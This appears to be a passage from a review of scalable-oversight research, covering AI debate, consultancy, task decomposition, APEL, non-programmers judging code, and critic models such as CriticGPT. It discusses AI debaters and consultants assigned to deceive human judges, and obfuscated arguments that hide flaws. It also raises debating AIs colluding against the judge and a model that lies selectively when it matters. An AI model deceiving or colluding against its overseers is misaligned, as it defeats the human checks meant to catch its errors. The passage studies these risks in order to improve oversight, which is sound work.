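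This makes follow-up questions awkward, because they are useful precisely when they depend on what the AI has just told the person. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing them with a standard check that the person uses with a fixed probability. If the person uses the 40% check half the time and the follow-up questions catch nothing, a false claim has at most a 0.81 probability of passing each round. The bound falls to 12% after ten passes and below 5% after 15, but by then the guarantee for a true claim is down to 40%.

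The guarantee also helps only if a good check exists. When the 1,024-step argument supports a false claim, a random check has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the flaw. With the same 95% execution bound, ten rounds would guarantee a true claim only a 54% chance of passing. The false claim could pass with a probability of up to 99%, which makes the protocol's false-pass bound useless against an obfuscated argument.

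Some tasks have a structure that makes errors easier to catch. Checking the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers, is one of them. Freivalds' check multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of numbers, and a wrong product fails at least half the time, however well someone has hidden the error. Zhang and colleagues compared five such checks with one direct multiplication, giving the person the same total effort for each:

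| | False product accepted, at most | True product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five Freivalds checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five smaller checks met both targets, which were to accept at most 5% of false products and at least 90% of true ones. But the researchers assumed a value for how mentally demanding each task would be, and direct multiplication would also meet both targets if its value were halved.

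No person has yet supplied these numbers; in the paper's simulations, a second language model played the reviewer. It rejected most of the wrong answers that the first model had been told to defend. But when neither model had such instructions, the answers that the reviewer accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models and no more accurate for others.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

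It is disputed whether research of this kind can produce a method good enough for AI far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that such AI could kill everyone, debated Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, and gustaf (2026) published the debate as *Transcript*. They began by taking turns to state beliefs they expected the other to reject, while the listener raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman AI was "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving, now chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution, held his hand high to show strong disagreement.

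In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had argued that people can't inspect the output of a much more capable AI and tell what its consequences would be, and that AIs set against each other could learn to cooperate. Cooperation would undermine all three debate results, which depend on each side wanting to win. If both AIs prefer that the judge accept a false claim, neither will point out the flaw. Zhang and colleagues' protocol avoids this problem because it has no second AI, but it requires checks with a known chance of catching a false claim. Yudkowsky's point about inspection is a reason to doubt that people will have such checks for the most important decisions.

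Irving disagrees, but not because he thinks present methods are enough. In a podcast interview recorded two months earlier (Reed, 2026), he said he expected a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. His theoretical work looks for conditions under which an honest AI could win a debate without being smarter than a dishonest one. Researchers can investigate these conditions by looking for real questions with stable arguments and testing whether debaters can exploit unstable ones.

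Experiments have so far done little to settle the matter. Irving thinks the follow-up studies were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and hopes for more experiments with human participants and datasets designed to expose the problem.

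## People who do not program judging programs

Many debate experiments create a knowledge gap between judge and AI by hiding a text that the judge could easily have read. With computer code, researchers don't need to hide anything, because someone who has never programmed can look at a whole program and still have no idea whether it works. Researchers can also check the judge's answer easily by running the program. Attempts to help non-programmers oversee code have asked them to judge what a program does, repair one piece of it at a time, or judge an argument about it.

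### Choosing a program by its results

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, wanted people who didn't know the database language SQL to pick the right SQL query for a question written in English. Their system, APEL, shows a person a tiny database and several possible answers to the question, and the person says which answer is right without ever seeing a query.

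Zhong and colleagues generated the candidate queries with Codex, an early OpenAI language model for code, asking it for 4,000 attempts at each question. They grouped queries that gave the same results on 1,000 random databases and kept the 16 largest groups. Versions that Codex wrote more often started with a higher probability.

One question asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A candidate query lists the first names of dog owners and those of cat owners, then returns every name on both lists. If Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, the query returns "Alice", although neither student has both pets. Even an expert reading the query might miss this mistake, but anyone who sees a table with the two Alices can tell that the answer is wrong.

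Suppose this faulty query starts with a probability of 60% and a correct one with 40% (both figures are invented). The table also contains Ben, who has both pets, so the person can choose "Alice and Ben", "Ben" or "none of the above". During a session, APEL assumes that people know the answer 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random, which gives them an 80% chance of picking the right option and a 10% chance of picking each wrong one. If the person picks "Ben", the probability of the correct query rises to (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 84%. APEL stops asking when a query passes 90% or after three questions, so the person would get another table. A second answer in favour of the same query would raise its probability to 98%.

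APEL chooses tables by expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer would reduce uncertainty about which query is right. In the example, the uncertainty starts at 0.97 bits (a fair coin toss has one bit), and the question removes about 0.43 bits. A table on which both queries return the same names would remove none.

The table must also be small enough to read, so APEL looks for the most informative database with no more than 30 records. It generates many large random databases, keeps the most informative one, and then deletes 5% of its records at a time. If a deletion loses information, APEL tries up to 20 different deletions. It takes values from real databases where possible, because a table that puts the United States in Asia confuses people.

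A simulated person who never made mistakes picked the right query for 91% of questions after seeing up to three such databases. Seeing one full sample database instead gave 86%, but the sample databases averaged 33,295 records.

Zhong and colleagues then recruited 11 university students who had never used SQL and weren't studying computer science. The students worked on 240 questions from a dataset called SPIDER, with an average of 2.5 students per question. They chose the right option 72% of the time, and APEL combined their answers. The table gives the percentage of questions with a correct query:

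| Difficulty | Codex's first choice | Students using APEL | SPIDER's experts | Correct query among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78 | 83 | 93 | 91 |
| Medium | 65 | 80 | 78 | 91 |
| Hard | 43 | 73 | 63 | 92 |
| Extra hard | 36 | 47 | 50 | 69 |
| All | 59 | 75 | 75 | 88 |

The students scored 16 points higher than the model alone on a task none of them could have done unaided. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, by contrast, participants questioned a chatbot about subjects they didn't know and scored lower than the model. The results probably differ because the students knew something useful, namely what the English question meant.

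The tie with the experts is less impressive than it looks. The experts had written their queries without a model's help, and SPIDER favoured short, plausible queries that would be easy for models to learn. Two of the researchers also used APEL to make the new answer key, and their corrections to 61 of the 240 original queries put the experts at 75%. SPIDER's corresponding author endorsed the corrections. One fixed a query for the youngest person that returned a single name even when several people tied. Still, a key made with APEL may favour the kinds of distinction that APEL brings out.

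The method can't find a query the model never proposed, which limited the students to 88%. If all the candidates share a mistake, no table will reveal it. Some questions were also hard for reasons unrelated to programming. One required adding 170,115 and 50,456, and another asked how many friends Kyle had when the table contained two Kyles.

### Splitting a program into pieces people can repair

A wrong result shows that a program is faulty but not how to fix it. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, a separate paper from their RLHF study, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to make faulty programs easier to repair. Their human study took 177 hours and had 30 participants, all of whom knew Python. The 19 "non-experts" could solve medium-level puzzles on LeetCode, a practice site, but rarely hard ones. The 11 experts could solve hard ones, and six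 of them had won medals at national or international programming olympiads.

The researchers picked 30 programs that GPT-4 had written to solve competition problems and that had failed at least one test. A model then rewrote each program as a set of smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask. The rewriting was not supposed to fix anything, so the researchers checked that the old and new versions gave the same outputs on the tests.

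To compare different ways of splitting a program, Wen and colleagues defined "assistive value". They measured the share of tests the program passed at each moment while a person repaired it, and added this up over the session:

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aₜ) dt

Here Aₜ is the program after t minutes of repair, eval is the share of tests it passes, and T is the length of the session. The assistive value is higher when the repaired program passes more tests and when the repair happens sooner. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at the start of a 60-minute session. If someone fixes it completely after 20 minutes, the assistive value is 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 48. If the fix takes 50 minutes, the value is 30, and if nobody fixes the program, it is 24.

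Wen and colleagues split programs in different ways, and participants repaired them and wrote down what helped or hindered them. The researchers chose five pairs, each with a more helpful and a less helpful version, and put them in GPT-4's prompt as examples. GPT-4 then criticized a new split, rewrote it in response, and chose the most promising of several versions.

Programmers were bad at predicting which version would help them. When they compared two versions without repairing them, they picked the one with the higher assistive value 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked it 66.7% of the time without the examples and 78.1% with them. A developer could not have used the programmers' preferences to train a more helpful assistant.

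With the learned splits, non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the programs instead of 30%, and took 12 minutes instead of 40 minutes to reach an average of 68% of tests passed. Wen and colleagues emphasize that this brought non-experts up to the level of unassisted experts, who repaired 56.7%. But experts with the same help repaired 90%, so both groups gained 33.3 points and the gap between them stayed the same.

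In one program, GPT-4 put two special cases into their own functions, and people quickly realized that a third was missing. Ought's judges, by contrast, had mostly failed to notice missing evidence in arguments about film reviews. Naming the cases a program covers may make an omission easier to spot, though this is only one example.

The participants knew that every program had a bug, and they could submit repairs and see how many hidden tests passed. An overseer would usually have neither advantage, and someone who already had a complete set of tests would have much less need to read the code. The experiment shows that good splitting helps programmers repair a bug they know exists, but it doesn't show whether splitting helps them notice one they haven't been told about. Wen and colleagues leave subtle errors, and people who can't program, to future work.

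### Debating what a function returns

Researchers in New York University's Alignment Research Group compared debate with consultancy, using judges with no programming experience. Judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would return. They could also search the web, but visited fewer than one site on average.

The group ran two pilots with five judges. The first used easy functions and GPT-4 Turbo, and the second used harder functions and Claude 3 Opus. In each pilot, every judge took part in two debates and two consultancies, making ten of each, all on the same four questions. If judges had got eight out of ten right, their true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from 44% to 97%. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats judgements by the same people on the same questions as independent.

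The researchers stopped because the models argued too badly for wrong answers. On easy questions, the models couldn't make a competent case for the false output. On harder ones, the models defending the true output also made too many mistakes. Consultancy was partly a check on the experiment, because a single adviser arguing for wrong answers should fool many judges who know nothing about code. But judges did well in the consultancies, which left little for an opposing debater to improve.

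The group didn't count this as evidence against debate. It isn't evidence for debate either, because judges who see through a clumsy argument may still fall for a good one. The models date from early 2024, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes about code, so a valid version of the experiment may now be easier to run.

A judge could have settled any of these questions by running the function. That makes the questions convenient for an experiment, but people would need debate for questions that a quick run can't answer, such as whether a program has a security flaw.

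### What the person has to know

| Approach | What the person judges | What they need | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small examples | The program's result | An understanding of the request | Faults that the examples don't trigger |
| Splitting into pieces | Part of the code | Some programming skill | Faults in how the pieces fit together |
| Debate | An argument about the code | The ability to follow a technical dispute | Faults that neither side can explain |

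Judging a program's results is the easiest method for a non-programmer, but it covers only the inputs someone tries. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 will pass 100 random tests 99% of the time. APEL does better than random testing because it searches for inputs on which the candidate programs give different outputs, but this works only if another candidate gets the rare case right.

Someone who knows the programming language can read code and find faults on inputs nobody has tried. An argument could in principle cover every possible input without the judge reading any code. But the judge then depends on the debaters, and a false step can go unfound, as Barnes and Christiano's long physics arguments showed. AI critics that point out bugs to professional reviewers partly avoid this problem, because the reviewers can read the line in question.

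### Checking AI-written code in practice

People who can't program now make software by describing what they want to a model and trying out the result, a practice called vibe coding. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals who do this. All three groups recognized that the code could be poor, but only non-developers reported never checking it before use. About 45% of professionals said they always checked it. The answers are self-reported, so some people may have exaggerated how much they check.

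People with a little training still struggle to understand programs. In the 2025 paper *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, 32 students on a first programming course understood functions written by a model in only 32.5% of 160 attempts. Even programmers struggle with some forms of checking. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman (2026) asked programmers to judge assertions, which are statements about what must be true when a program runs. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident in both cases. Poor explanations could make them less accurate and more confident.

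In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested whether a plain-language description of code removes the need for programming skill. Ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development read descriptions of how a model had analysed sales data. The researchers had corrected these descriptions by hand to match the code. A note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three people who did best received a bonus.

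Participants did not consistently catch any of the flaws, even though some required no technical knowledge to spot. In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In another, it looked for ways to increase sales but never considered an advertising budget larger than those the company had already tried. Nobody objected, although spending more is an obvious option for a marketer.

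Virk and Liu then gave 18 new participants descriptions divided into clear steps, sometimes with two alternatives to each step. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps spotted the problem with the single price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. The alternatives were often too technical for participants to judge, but on four of the eight tasks, people who saw them found the most flaws. These differences are only suggestive because the groups had just nine people each.

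These participants judged a description of the method, which makes them more like the NYU judges than the students using APEL. Many said they would rather see graphs and concrete results. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) likewise argues that what people see should fit the task, such as a rendered page for a website or a summary of how a data program handles missing values.

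Another approach is to get the requirements right before the model writes any code. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, had a model turn a vague request for a website into a series of multiple-choice questions, which users could also answer with "don't know" or "don't care". A second model scored the resulting plan against a detailed list of what the user wanted. The figures are the percentage of requirements met:

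| Model writing the plan | No questions | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 50 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 | 36 | 55 |

Zhou and colleagues highlight Gemini's 54% improvement over free conversation. But Gemini did better when it asked no questions than in free conversation, and the improvement over asking no questions is 19%. A model that had the full list of requirements simulated the users. One real non-expert tried the system on ten cases, and the plans improved as that person answered more questions, but a good plan doesn't show that the finished website follows it.

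*FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) lets people state what an app should do in terms of its buttons and displays. In one example, a shopper enters a discount code and the page displays "Discount applied!", but the total never changes. The user can specify that clicking the button must update both the displayed total and the saved one. A program then checks the code for a path from the button to each total, so the user doesn't have to read the code or rely on a model to judge it.

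FlowCheck found all 30 faults that Vir and colleagues had planted in four apps, with no false alarms, while the best of three language models found at most 26. This tests the checking program more than the user, who still has to think of the expectation that would expose a fault. The researchers also found 23 failures in model-built apps with no planted faults, and FlowCheck's rules could fully express 11 of them. Some of the others involved gestures such as swiping, which may require running the app to check.

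## Debates before a judge who has not read the source

Most debate experiments with human judges withhold a short story from the judge rather than recruit judges who lack a skill. The stories usually come from QuALITY, the reading comprehension dataset that Bowman and colleagues also used. Two debaters who have the full text argue for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong but plausible. The judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. Software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story, so a debater can misrepresent the plot but can't pass off an invented quotation as verified. Because the stories are fiction, judges can rarely work out the answer from general knowledge.

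### Early experiments with quotations and arguments

In the first tests, judges could look briefly at the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and one to three quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose an answer. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate when they also saw the quotations. Adding the arguments for both answers did not improve accuracy further.

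The two sides had written their arguments independently, without answering each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. With the story and quotations, judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time and otherwise abstained. When they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the arguments again had no clear effect.

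### One debate, turn by turn

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave the judge no direct access to the story. Their 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer, then asked questions or ended the debate.

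A judge who gave the right answer a probability p and continued the debate t times scored log₂(p) − 0.05t. Ignoring the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who answers 50% scores −1, and one who is 99% sure scores −0.01 if right and −6.6 if wrong. Judges maximize their average score by reporting what they believe and by continuing only when they expect to learn enough to offset the deduction.

One debate concerned a spy story called "The Cool War". The judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge started by giving each answer a 50% chance of being right.

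In the opening statements, the honest debater quoted a report that two Cuban agents, arrested with a cache of weapons, had blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them. The dishonest debater quoted what Pashkov told the Cubans just before the sale: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge lowered the probability of the right answer to 30%, asked the honest debater whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov, and asked the dishonest debater to quote the whole sale scene.

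The honest debater replied with a line in which Pashkov gives his hospital gown size as "Short and fat". The dishonest debater quoted more of the sale, including a joke about retiring Latin American dictators to Siberia. The judge moved to 60% for the right answer, but still wanted to know how Pashkov had framed the Cubans and asked again for the full scene.

In the third round, the honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov left an invoice in a stolen car, where it was later found. Pashkov had taken the invoice from the Cubans. The dishonest debater finally quoted part of the sale scene, which included Pashkov putting that invoice in his pocket. The judge noted that the honest debater's evidence came later in the story and that the opponent hadn't contested it, and ended the debate at 99%.

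The dishonest debater's best quotation was genuine, and it misled the judge only until someone who knew the rest of the plot supplied the missing events. In a consultancy on the same question, a single consultant defended the wrong answer for eleven turns. When the judge asked what evidence the other side would use, the consultant mentioned the arrest but not the invoice in the car. The judge then asked for the story's opening and closing lines, which didn't help, and finished 60% confident in the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts to show the contrast, so they are not typical cases.

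### Accuracy with human and AI debaters

Across the whole experiment, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and 74% of 96 consultancies with people (p = 0.04). The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for the consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

When GPT-4 argued, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 rarely misled judges when it defended a wrong answer as a consultant. They were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it defended a right answer. GPT-4 also made little use of the story. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people.

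Judges look worse under their own scoring rule. Their scores averaged −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. A judge who answered 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1. Judges could be right three times out of four and still score below −1 because the rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who is 95% sure of the wrong answer loses 4.3 points.

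Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results from AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy of the model that could not see the story chose the most persuasive. Each debate lasted three rounds, and consultants had twice as many words per turn as each debater, so that the total length was equal. The 21 human judges, selected from 30 after training, answered 60% of questions correctly with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate. Their accuracy in debates was the same whether or not they could ask questions, although questions had seemed very useful in the Pashkov case.

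Something besides better arguments contributed to the improvement over the earlier GPT-4 debates. In their first pilot, Khan and colleagues used ordinary GPT-4 without choosing among drafts, and debate still beat consultancy. Their selection of judges and the fixed number of rounds may have helped. In the earlier experiment, a third of wrong verdicts in human debates came from judges who stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds.

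Both teams read through the cases that judges got wrong and recorded the causes. The figures are percentages of wrong verdicts, and one verdict can have several causes:

| Cause | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debate: honest side used its evidence poorly | 46 | 67 |
| Debate: judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38 | 25 |
| Debate: too little response to the other side | 21 | 26 |
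| Consultancy: judge couldn't extract the key evidence | 52 | 74 |

The first column covers only about 25 wrong verdicts for each protocol, but the two analyses agree on the main difference between the protocols. When judges in consultancies were wrong, it was usually because a dishonest adviser had withheld evidence, and the judges couldn't tell whether a missing quotation was hidden or didn't exist. In debates that ended in a wrong verdict, a debater usually had the relevant passage and a reason to use it, but quoted a weaker one instead.

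### More persuasive debaters

When two copies of the same model debate, the judge's accuracy is the share of debates that the honest copy wins. Making both copies more persuasive therefore raises accuracy only if it helps the honest copy more. Khan and colleagues found that it did help the honest copy more when a model judged debaters of varying strength. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness lowered accuracy because it helped the dishonest consultants more than the honest ones.

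The evidence from human judges is more limited. Judges were less accurate with two weaker models as debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with GPT-4 in any of the team's experiments, but the questions were different. Michael and colleagues point to the same trend in their own data. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy, though neither change was statistically significant.

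The trend is plausible because a skilled honest debater can find better passages in the story, while a skilled dishonest one has less true material to find. The table suggests that honest debaters often had room to improve. But the dishonest side may also have been unusually weak in these experiments. Khan's models had been trained in ways that encourage honesty and tended to concede when told to defend a false answer, though the researchers reduced this tendency by choosing tempting wrong answers. Training models to win debates could remove the dishonest side's handicap. Michael and colleagues also accept that their human debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that would work.

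Presentation unrelated to the evidence also moved judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points in a Brown University study with 369 participants, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026).

It is also unclear how much the arguments contribute. Khan and colleagues found that a model judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Parrish's human judges had likewise benefited from quotations but not from arguments. The later human experiments don't contradict this, because they compared debate with consultancy and didn't test judges who saw only the two sides' quotations. In a survey of 16 of Khan's judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. Debate may therefore help mainly by giving each side a reason to look for passages that hurt the other's case.

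### Why consultancy is easy to beat

In debate, someone always argues for the truth, while in assigned consultancy the consultant does so only half the time. Debate could therefore outperform consultancy just because the judge hears both cases, even if the debaters' replies to each other add nothing.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these two effects with a comparison called double consultancy. The judge, in this case a model, sees two consultants who argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. Accuracy, in percent, was:

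| | One consultant | Two consultants | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 73.5 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Harder questions | 56.7 | 62.0 | 65.7 |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine points on both sets of questions. On the easier set, hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of that lead. On the harder set, it accounted for 5.3 points, and the exchange between debaters accounted for the other 3.7.

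Open consultancy is harder for debate to beat, because a knowledgeable adviser who is free to choose an answer will usually choose correctly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2024 post by Fabien Roger on open consultancy.

Michael's results give a rough idea of how much harder. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those sessions. With an overall accuracy of 74% and equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, they must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones. If an adviser chooses the right answer with probability r and judges behave as before, their accuracy will be 0.88r + 0.60(1 − r). In percent:

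| Adviser chooses the right answer | Judge questions the adviser | Judge always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74 | 50 |
| 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 86 | 84 | 86 |
| 95 | 87 | 95 |

Once the consultant is right 86% of the time, open consultancy matches the 84% accuracy that judges reached in human debates. A judge who always agreed with that consultant would be right 86% of the time. Real judges would probably trust an open consultant more than one who lies half the time, which would make them more accurate when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong.

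The same problem affects Khan's results. GPT-4 Turbo answered 92.5% of questions correctly when it could read the story, while human judges who watched it debate reached 88%. Accepting the model's own answer would therefore have been more accurate than judging the debate.

Defenders of the assigned version can reply that it was never meant to represent a helpful model, since Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst case in which the adviser may be deceiving the judge. A model that answers honestly 95% of the time and lies when it matters would have high average accuracy in open consultancy, but judges might still miss many of its lies. A fair comparison would report how often judges catch the adviser's wrong answers in open consultancy and how often debate exposes the same errors.

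### Judges with opinions of their own

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges on COVID-19, a subject many people have strong feelings about, using 121 claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature. They surveyed 650 people about their beliefs and chose 68 as judges, 34 whose views matched the scientific consensus ("mainstream") and 34 who were sceptical of it.

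The judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, in which GPT-4o argued from reference sources and answered questions, and judged the claim again. There were 448 sessions of each type. The table gives percentages of sessions, with the sceptics' last two figures calculated from the share who changed their answers:

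| Judges and protocol | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2 | 71.1 | 8.6 | 15.5 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4 | 55.9 | 22.9 | 15.4 |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0 | 69.0 | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 19.9 |

Rahman and colleagues emphasize that mainstream judges' final scores were 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, while their improvement during debates was 6.9 points. Sceptics' final scores were 4.7 points higher with debate, but this difference was not statistically significant.

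As the last two columns show, the mainstream judges' gap arose because consultancy led them into new mistakes far more often than debate did. The two methods corrected their existing mistakes equally often. Most of the new mistakes came from consultants whom the researchers had assigned to argue for the wrong answer. When such a consultant opposed a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it in 46 of 76 sessions and sceptics in 25 of 64. Debate would probably have had a smaller advantage over consultants who were free to choose an answer.

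Judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after debates than after consultancies, though still not very informative. Their Brier score, the average squared distance between stated confidence and the truth, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges were overconfident in both protocols, especially when they were more than 80% sure. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a consultancy became 20 points more confident in their wrong answer, compared with 10 points in debates.

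These results are encouraging for judges who begin with an opinion, but they don't show that debate can overcome a strong false belief. The sceptics started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general views apparently had little influence on their answers. For example, one claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Someone who distrusts official advice on masks might accept this more readily than someone who believes in masks. A stricter test would use only claims that the judge's group tends to get wrong.

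### Would it work for a judge who could not understand the text?

Hiding a story from the judge recreates one important part of overseeing an expert, because the judge can't check the debaters' claims directly and has to rely on each side to expose the other's false ones. Michael and colleagues argue that this resembles judging systems that know far more than the judge does. Using a hidden story also gives researchers questions with clear answers and judges who start out knowing nothing about the material, which are hard to combine in any other subject.

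But a judge who lacks only the text can understand the evidence once they see it. When the honest debater quoted the passage where Pashkov leaves the invoice in the car, the judge needed no training to understand it. If the question had been whether a drug trial used the right statistical test, a verified quotation from the paper would show what the researchers wrote, but the judge might still not know whether they were right. An opponent's explanation could help, but the judge would then have to decide which explanation to believe, and checking quotations against the source can't settle that.

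Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was true. They suggest other subjects would need their own kinds of evidence, such as simulations for mathematics or experimental data for physics. These would limit what debaters can invent, but a layperson can misread a simulation much more easily than a short story.

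Some expert knowledge may not fit into quotations. A debater in Michael's experiment could settle the average question by quoting a few passages, whereas a doctor's suspicion about a scan may come from having seen thousands of others. The physics debates that Barnes and Christiano ran showed another problem, which is that an honest expert could know an argument was wrong without being able to show the judge where. Michael and colleagues did not find this problem to be significant, but a debate about a short story is unlikely to involve an argument so long that nobody can find the flaw.

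The direct evidence on weaker judges is limited and mostly discouraging. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate general knowledge questions before Claude 2, a less capable model, Claude did no better than when it answered alone. They suspected that it was too weak to weigh the arguments. New York University ran pilots with judges who couldn't program, but the pilots were too small and the debaters too unskilled to show whether debate helps human judges. The COVID-19 study comes closest to testing a real knowledge gap. Debate raised accuracy there from 63% to 70%, a much smaller gain than the 28 points over unaided judges in Khan's experiment. The two experiments used different questions, judges and models, so the type of gap may not explain the difference.

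An experiment could separate the two gaps by holding debates about medical papers before doctors and laypeople, and letting half of each group read the paper. The doctors who hadn't read it would be in the same position as the judges of the story debates. The laypeople who had read it would have all the evidence but lack the training to interpret it. Their improvement from debate would be a better guide to overseeing an AI whose work people can see but not follow.

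## Critiques, evidence and partial judgements

In a debate, each AI defends one answer and attacks the other. A critique model, or critic, only lists possible flaws in an answer, and a person decides which are real. Critics should help if confirming a flaw takes less skill than finding it. Researchers have also tried giving people evidence without a conclusion, sending them only the questions an AI is unsure about, and asking specialists which answers they can rule out.

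### A critic for summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained an OpenAI model to summarize some aspect of a passage and to criticize such summaries. The model learned to criticize by imitating critiques that labellers wrote of its summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

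The researchers then asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in summaries of longer passages. Some worked alone, while others saw eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. When judging the model's own summaries, they criticized 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, while people working alone criticized 54% and gave an average of 5.6.

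Saunders and colleagues tested whether people found more flaws with the critic only because they accepted bad criticism. They used summaries that labellers had written to mislead, each with a deliberate flaw that its writer had recorded. People with the critic found that flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without it. The summary writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid and 73% of the unassisted ones.

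The share of invalid critiques barely changed, but their number rose because people wrote more critiques. Valid critiques increased from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones increased from about 0.23 to 0.39.

A critic's failure to find flaws is weak evidence that an answer is sound. Saunders and colleagues compared their models' ability to detect that a summary was flawed with their ability to describe the flaw. The results suggest that the models had relevant knowledge that didn't appear in their critiques, and the researchers found no clear sign that larger models closed this gap.

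### A critic for code

People can only write critiques of flaws they notice, which limits what a model can learn by imitating them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, avoided this limit by paying contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts.

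The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew where the bug was. OpenAI used their rankings to train a critic, CriticGPT, by RLHF. By a simple extrapolation, a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much initial training compute to find planted bugs as well as CriticGPT did.

In one example, a program was supposed to open files only in the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get past the check by giving another folder a similar name. For instance, "/safedir2" would pass.

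CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they didn't know some of the software libraries and some bugs were very hard to spot. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

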